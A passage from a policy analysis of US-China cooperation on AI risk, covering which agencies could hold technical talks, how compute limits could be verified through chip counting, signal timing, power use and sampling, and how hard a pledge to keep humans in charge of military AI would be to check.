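Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear misuse could be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, since neither government wants others to acquire such weapons. Cyber is harder to discuss because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure. The NNSA may therefore be useful even though it isn't a cyber agency, as it has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024.

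The same gap exists in Beijing. The CAC can hold back a chatbot's release, but China has no body with clear responsibility for evaluating frontier risks. The Foreign Ministry can speak for China abroad, but it lacks the technical staff to judge a model and the rank to direct the relevant ministries. Commerce officials control trade measures, though higher bodies can overrule them in sensitive cases. The research network CnAISDA includes many of the right scientists but has no authority to negotiate.

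In the port example, the person who could read the agent's logs might therefore have no authority to speak for either government. MacCarthy and Schonander want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, to avoid repeating the mismatch at Geneva. Karson and Koh suggest a more permanent version, modelled on the American centre that handles nuclear notifications. A State Department official runs that centre with a military deputy, and an AI version could have a deputy from CAISI. It would still need a Chinese counterpart with similar access to experts.

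American and Chinese experts hardly know each other. According to Asia Society, American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at summits where both were present. The Beijing Academy of AI, a prominent Chinese institute, has been on the US Entity List since 2025, which makes inviting it awkward. Private funders could pay for meetings where the likely specialists get to know each other, without waiting for either government. Asia Society expects the official process to take at least a year or two.

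### What an inspector could see

A hotline for AI incidents and an exchange of testing methods need little verification, because neither requires a country to restrain its AI development. A limit on computing power or training would need extensive verification, since each side would gain by cheating.

Chips are the easiest thing to count because few factories make the advanced ones, and most of them cross a border before reaching their users. But the lowest and highest estimates of chip smuggling into China differ by the equivalent of more than a million H100s, and an inspector starting with that much uncertainty could not enforce a tight limit on the total.

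Signal timing can help show where a chip is. A signal in optical fibre travels roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a message from a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It could be in Johor but not in mainland China. The check requires a secure identity on each chip, because otherwise a smuggler could have another machine answer for it. It also works only for chips whose owners keep them connected.

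Large data centres are difficult to hide. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps twice that including its share of the server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 would need about 140 megawatts, along with substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The 570 or so chips that reach the threshold in Washington's November rule would need only 0.8 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply. Eleven chips running a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would draw about 15 kilowatts. With luck, outside observation can detect a secret frontier project, but it can't detect a small laboratory modifying a model or a criminal using one.

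A photograph also cannot show what the chips are doing. An operator could use the same building to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Inspectors would need to go inside or examine trustworthy records to find out which, but they could check a random sample. If an operator had falsified the records of 1% of its declared chips, a random check of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. Sampling cannot find chips the operator never declared.

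Companies would also fear that inspectors were there to steal their methods. Researchers have proposed ways around this, such as having developers save snapshots of a model during training so that an inspector can rerun short stretches and confirm the record. These schemes are still experimental, and no rival governments rely on them. Satellite images, customs data, electricity records and random inspections need no new technology, but the inspections and many of the records require permission that neither country has offered. Some things would stay hidden even with permission. Copying a model's weights to another country leaves no physical trace, and better training methods steadily reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability.

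Released models are easier to check than the training runs that produced them. Once a Chinese company publishes weights, American testers can measure whether the model helps people make pathogens, but Chinese testers cannot do the same with a closed American model. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and they would not put such access on the agenda themselves. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a system's safety without access to it, but officials in Washington can easily see this as an attempt to get American technology. The most practical form of verification available today therefore mostly lets Americans check Chinese models, and Beijing has reason to object if Washington asks for more of it.

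### Checking a promise about weapons

The pledge of human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit, is far harder to verify than a limit on chips. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The broadest of Bessent's versions, quoted more fully in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), covers "any military decisions that SI makes". Under that wording, the machine could still make the decision as long as a human is somehow involved. The human might choose the target, approve the machine's choice or only hold a switch that could stop it.

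*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) considers international limits on AI unlikely even for nuclear weapons, because verification would be daunting despite highly intrusive inspections. Limits on conventional weapons would be harder still to verify. A drone that waits for an operator's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a technician could change the software soon after the inspectors left. The presence of a human in the control room would also prove little. If a system proposed 1,000 targets a day and an officer spent 20 seconds on each, one person could approve them all in about five and a half hours without seriously considering any.

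The promise would therefore depend on each country wanting to keep it anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander interpret the Lima statement on nuclear weapons this way, arguing that the governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, not whether to follow it. That is reassuring for nuclear launches, since neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war, but much less so for drones. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its operator, and an army whose drones can then choose their own targets will keep fighting while the other's drones fail. In a war over Taiwan, each side would have a strong motive to break the promise and to suspect that the other already had.

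Some useful steps don't require inspectors. CSIS proposes testing any AI system for a tendency to escalate or a bias about particular countries before it supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions. The two militaries could compare how they design such tests without revealing the systems. Each could also independently follow the advice in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* to limit AI in nuclear forces to tasks where mistakes have small consequences, people have time to review the output and operators can isolate a system that fails.

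The two sides still need a common meaning for "involved". Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University with laying the groundwork for the Lima statement. Brookings is praising its own project, but former officers and scholars could sensibly meet to work through cases that serving officials would rather avoid. They could begin with the drone swarm and ask whether a general who orders the launch counts as involved in what each drone attacks an hour later.
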